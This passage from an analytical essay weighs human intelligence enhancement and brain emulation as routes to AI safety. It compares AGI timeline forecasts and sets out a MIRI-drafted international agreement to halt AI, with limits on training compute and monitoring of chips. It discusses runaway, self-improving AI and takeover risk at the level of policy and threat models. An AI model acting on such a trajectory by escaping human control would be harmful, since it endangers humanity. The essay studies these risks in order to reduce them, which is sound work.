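He also applies Bostrom and Ord's "reversal test". He argues that making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the danger from AI, and that today's level is unlikely to be exactly the safest one, so making people more intelligent probably would reduce it. He accepts that this isn't a proof. The weakest step is the claim that lower intelligence wouldn't reduce the danger, because less intelligent people might have taken centuries longer to build computers, let alone dangerous AI.

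Benson-Tilsen has also collected the arguments against his own position. *HIA and X-risk part 2* divides AI research into "Red" work, which trains huge models in data centres, and "Blue" work, which looks for new ideas and can use ordinary computers. Enhanced people would probably speed up Blue work more than Red work, because it depends most on difficult ideas. Blue work is also harder for governments to detect. Passing new laws depends more on explaining the danger to voters and politicians, most of whom would not be enhanced. Researchers could therefore get ahead of regulators, perhaps suddenly. AI companies might also hurry to finish before enhanced people could replace or stop them.

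He doesn't believe all of these arguments, but some make him hesitate. They fit present behaviour, since money and status already draw many able people into AI research. He answers that a society that steers its cleverest people into dangerous work has a deep problem, and that solving it will take more intelligence. He could give this answer to almost any evidence that enhancement was doing harm, so it is a weak reason to go ahead.

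### The order in which technologies arrive

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that people may be unable to prevent a technology forever but can influence the order in which technologies arrive. He recommended "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them.

Some risks, such as the risk of nuclear war, build up with each year of waiting. Others come with a particular step, such as building a superintelligence, and better preparation can reduce them. Suppose each year of waiting adds a 0.1 per cent risk of some other catastrophe, or about 2.5 per cent over 25 years. Waiting 25 years is then worthwhile if it cuts the risk from superintelligence from 20 per cent to 10 per cent.

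Bostrom thought the danger of waiting was low by comparison. Kenzi Amodei, whose objections appear in *Superintelligence 27*, was less sure. Astronomers have seen no sign of alien civilisations, so something may destroy most civilisations before they spread through space. A runaway AI would probably spread as visibly as its makers would have, so it doesn't explain why astronomers see nothing. Some other danger might explain it, and that danger could strike while people wait.

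Enhancing people before building superintelligence fits Bostrom's policy fairly well, because more capable people would go through the same transition to AI. Putting emulation first adds another transition, because people would have to survive the arrival of emulations and then the arrival of AI that outclassed the emulations. The second transition might be gentler, because emulations would already be numerous and fast, and closer in ability than humans are to the AI they had to control. Bostrom concluded that emulation probably makes the first transition safer, but its effect on the total risk is unclear.

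Let *a* be the chance of disaster if AI comes first, *b* the chance of disaster when emulations arrive, and *c* the chance of disaster when emulations later build AI. Emulation first is safer if

(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*) > 1 − *a*

If *a* is 20 per cent and *b* is 5 per cent, *c* must be below about 16 per cent. But an attempt at emulation might produce neuromorphic AI first, which Bostrom considered the most dangerous kind. In The Conversation, he compared its makers to students who copy a classmate's exam answers and so understand less of what they write. If half of all attempts at emulation ended this way, and 30 per cent of those led to disaster, *c* would have to be below about 5 per cent. These percentages are invented, but they show that pursuing emulation could be dangerous even if emulation itself were very safe.

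### Eth's case for emulation first

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, agrees with Bostrom about neuromorphic AI but still prefers emulation to AI built from scratch. He draws safety as a J-shaped curve. As a design becomes more like a human brain, it first becomes less safe, because it is messier and harder to align, and then much safer once it is close enough to a brain to include compassion and other human values. The curve illustrates Eth's judgement rather than measurements.

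He expects an emulation to tolerate small mistakes, since brains do. Psychologists and psychiatrists could screen it for antisocial tendencies. A single emulation would be about as able as a person, and none of the billions of people alive has taken over the world. The brain's messy design would also limit how quickly an emulation could improve itself, giving others more time to stop it.

Emulations of able and ethical people could then build AI from scratch. At Hanson's thousandfold speed, they could also show it much more of what people value than biological teachers could. Eth concedes that a competitive economy would select emulations for profitability rather than ethics, and that AI developers under the same competitive pressure might neglect safety.

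djbinder's memo casts doubt on several of these advantages. People can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak, but slightly wrong learning rules could gradually disturb an emulation. djbinder also thinks researchers can see more of what happens inside a language model than inside a brain. And at the memo's limit of five times human speed, emulated teachers would produce much less feedback than Eth hoped.

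### Whether to fund emulation research

Benson-Tilsen and djbinder both argue against a large emulation programme. Benson-Tilsen fears that the research would be powerful enough to cause harm, while djbinder expects it to progress too slowly to help much.

Benson-Tilsen would welcome a finished human emulation, which might improve itself and protect humanity from dangerous AI. But he thinks solving between 5 and 95 per cent of the problem would make matters worse, because AI companies could use the partial results. He compares this to AI safety research, some of which studied AI closely enough to be useful and, in his view, sped up AI without making it safe.

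Supporters can answer that some kinds of brain research, such as the connectomics that Byrnes favoured, help emulation more than they help AI. Eth favours nanoscale probes that would measure activity inside the synapses of a living brain. He thinks emulation needs this detail, while neuromorphic AI needs general principles. The distinction is reasonable, but AI companies could also use such detailed measurements to work out the brain's learning rules.

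djbinder's objection concerns timing. The memo expects emulations to arrive after artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most things people can. They would matter mainly if governments then agreed to stop improving AI, and if emulations were ready before the agreement collapsed. Suppose it has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month, emulations take *T* months to build, and earlier funding saves Δ months. The chance that the saved time makes the difference is roughly

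Δ × *h* × *e*<sup>−*hT*</sup>

where *e* is about 2.718. This is largest when *h* = 1/*T*, so that the agreement lasts on average as long as the work. djbinder estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would save about 0.3 months. If *T* is 12, the chance is at most 0.9 per cent, and djbinder uses 0.3 per cent as more realistic. The memo then assumes a 1 per cent chance that the world reaches such an agreement and has a use for emulations, and a 10-point fall in the risk of catastrophe if they are ready in time. Multiplying the three gives a reduction of about three in a million.

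The best answer to djbinder is that governments might stop AI earlier. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want people to enhance their cognition, for instance through uploading, and then solve alignment. If governments halted AI before it reached human level, emulation researchers would have no superhuman help, so the work would take decades instead of a year. Money spent now could then save much more than 0.3 months, but the argument for funding emulation would depend on the halt lasting much longer.

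Emulation might also come sooner than djbinder expects. A commenter on Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's essay cited the prediction market Manifold, which put the chance of brain emulation by 2039 at 48 per cent. Another replied that such markets are weak evidence about distant events, because traders prefer bets that pay off soon.

### A child born in 2027

A child born in 2027 could start doing research at age 20 to 25, between 2047 and 2052. Whether that is too late depends on which forecasts are right, and the forecasters answered different questions.

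In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of prediction, when most of its panel would agree that AGI existed (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). To count as AGI, an AI had to be on sale and cost at most five times as much as equivalent human labour. It also had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

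The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. If it did, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance that it would come before 2039 and a 25 per cent chance that it would come after 2065. Together, these figures imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. On these numbers, a child born in 2027 would probably start working in a laboratory before AGI arrived.

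| Group | What the date refers to | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on the panel | AGI as defined above, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 (median) |
| Superforecasters on the panel | The same | 2047 (median) |
| Anthropic staff who answered a survey | AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery | By 2030, according to 91% |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a goal) |

Anthropic published its survey in October 2026 as *The AI expectations gap*. Its question and OpenAI's goal both concern milestones much narrower than outperforming almost every professional, so the dates conflict less than they seem to. But the narrower milestones matter more here, because an AI that could do AI research might start an intelligence explosion without being able to do every office job. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis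 and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for AI automating its own research range from 2028 to 2033. Researchers at MIRI wrote in *The Problem* that they would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away.

The panel may also be too cautious. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave AI a 60 per cent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026, as Live Science reported. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) shows that every forecaster it tracked who revised an AGI forecast between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date.

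If AGI had a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, the chance that it had not arrived by the end of 2050 would be 29 per cent. At 10 per cent a year, that chance would be 8 per cent, and at 20 per cent a year it would be less than 0.5 per cent.

Benson-Tilsen uses similar arithmetic in the *FAQ* to argue for starting now. Suppose that more funding let enhanced people save the world in 40 years instead of 50. That would help if AGI would otherwise have arrived in the ten years between. The probability of this is about 5 per cent if AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, and about 1 per cent if the annual chance is 10 per cent. He considers even 1 per cent very valuable. But the calculation assumes that AGI would be fatal if it came first, and that enhanced people would succeed completely.

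Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but Benson-Tilsen doubts it would be faster without an enormous research programme. Geneticists can already learn from the differences between millions of people, but someone testing a new brain treatment might wait a year to learn how it affected one volunteer, and would probably need many rounds of tests.

### Holding AI back

If the shorter forecasts are right, enhancement can't help unless something delays AI. In 2024, MIRI's leading proposal was for the whole world to prevent powerful AGI until people had developed intelligence augmentation, uploading or something similar. Benson-Tilsen compares a pause without such a plan to bailing out a leaking boat without ever patching the hull.

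Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, have drafted an international agreement to stop AI before it reaches superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition and bring in other countries. The agreement would ban any training run that used more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, slightly less than some near-frontier models of 2025 used. Smaller runs above 10<sup>22</sup> would need approval and monitoring. Owners would have to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility.

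The coalition would also restrict some research, because the computing power needed to reach a given ability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. Ten more years at that rate would reduce it by a factor of about 59,000, and inspectors couldn't watch every computer in the world. The halt might last for decades, until alignment researchers had a record of success over many years.

A single country could not secure a slower route alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped developing AI, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between just the United States and China might gain a couple of years before someone else caught up.

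Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a milder proposal from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, to delay superintelligence until 2040. This would leave more time for alignment research but not enough for genetic enhancement, since a child born in 2027 would be only 12 or 13 by then.

Some people who build AI want the means to slow it down. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees of AI companies asked the United States to support an international effort. They want tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

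Governments have talked mainly about keeping AI under human control. On 30 November 2026, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction and called on nations to agree that people must always control it. Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed AI that month. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should stay under human control. A MIRI memo collects Chinese statements since 2017 as evidence that China is willing to engage on global AI governance. None of these statements commits a government to a halt, and companies could keep people in control of AI research while continuing to make AI more capable.

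Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They think leaders would act if they understood the danger, and propose starting with smaller steps. They also accept that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but argue that a race to superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made.

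AI might also do the work that MIRI wants enhanced people to do. AI agents have already outperformed experienced researchers' ideas on some well-defined safety problems. A commenter on Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's essay suggested that advanced AI could also help enhance people. Scher and colleagues answer that early AI systems may be unable to solve the hardest alignment problems, and that people may be unable to trust the systems that can.

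Enhancement could eventually make the ban harder to maintain. The first enhanced researchers would start work around 2050, and those who ignored the ban could look for new AI methods on ordinary computers. MIRI's plan therefore depends on most of them supporting the ban, or on their solving alignment before others evade it.

A long halt would also have a downside for people alive today. Someone who is 60 now would be 84 in 2050, and might die of a disease that advanced AI could have cured. *Superintelligence 27* notes that people who care mainly about those already living have a reason to want faster progress. They would have more reason for caution once medicine offered a fair chance of much longer lives, because they would then have more to lose in a catastrophe.
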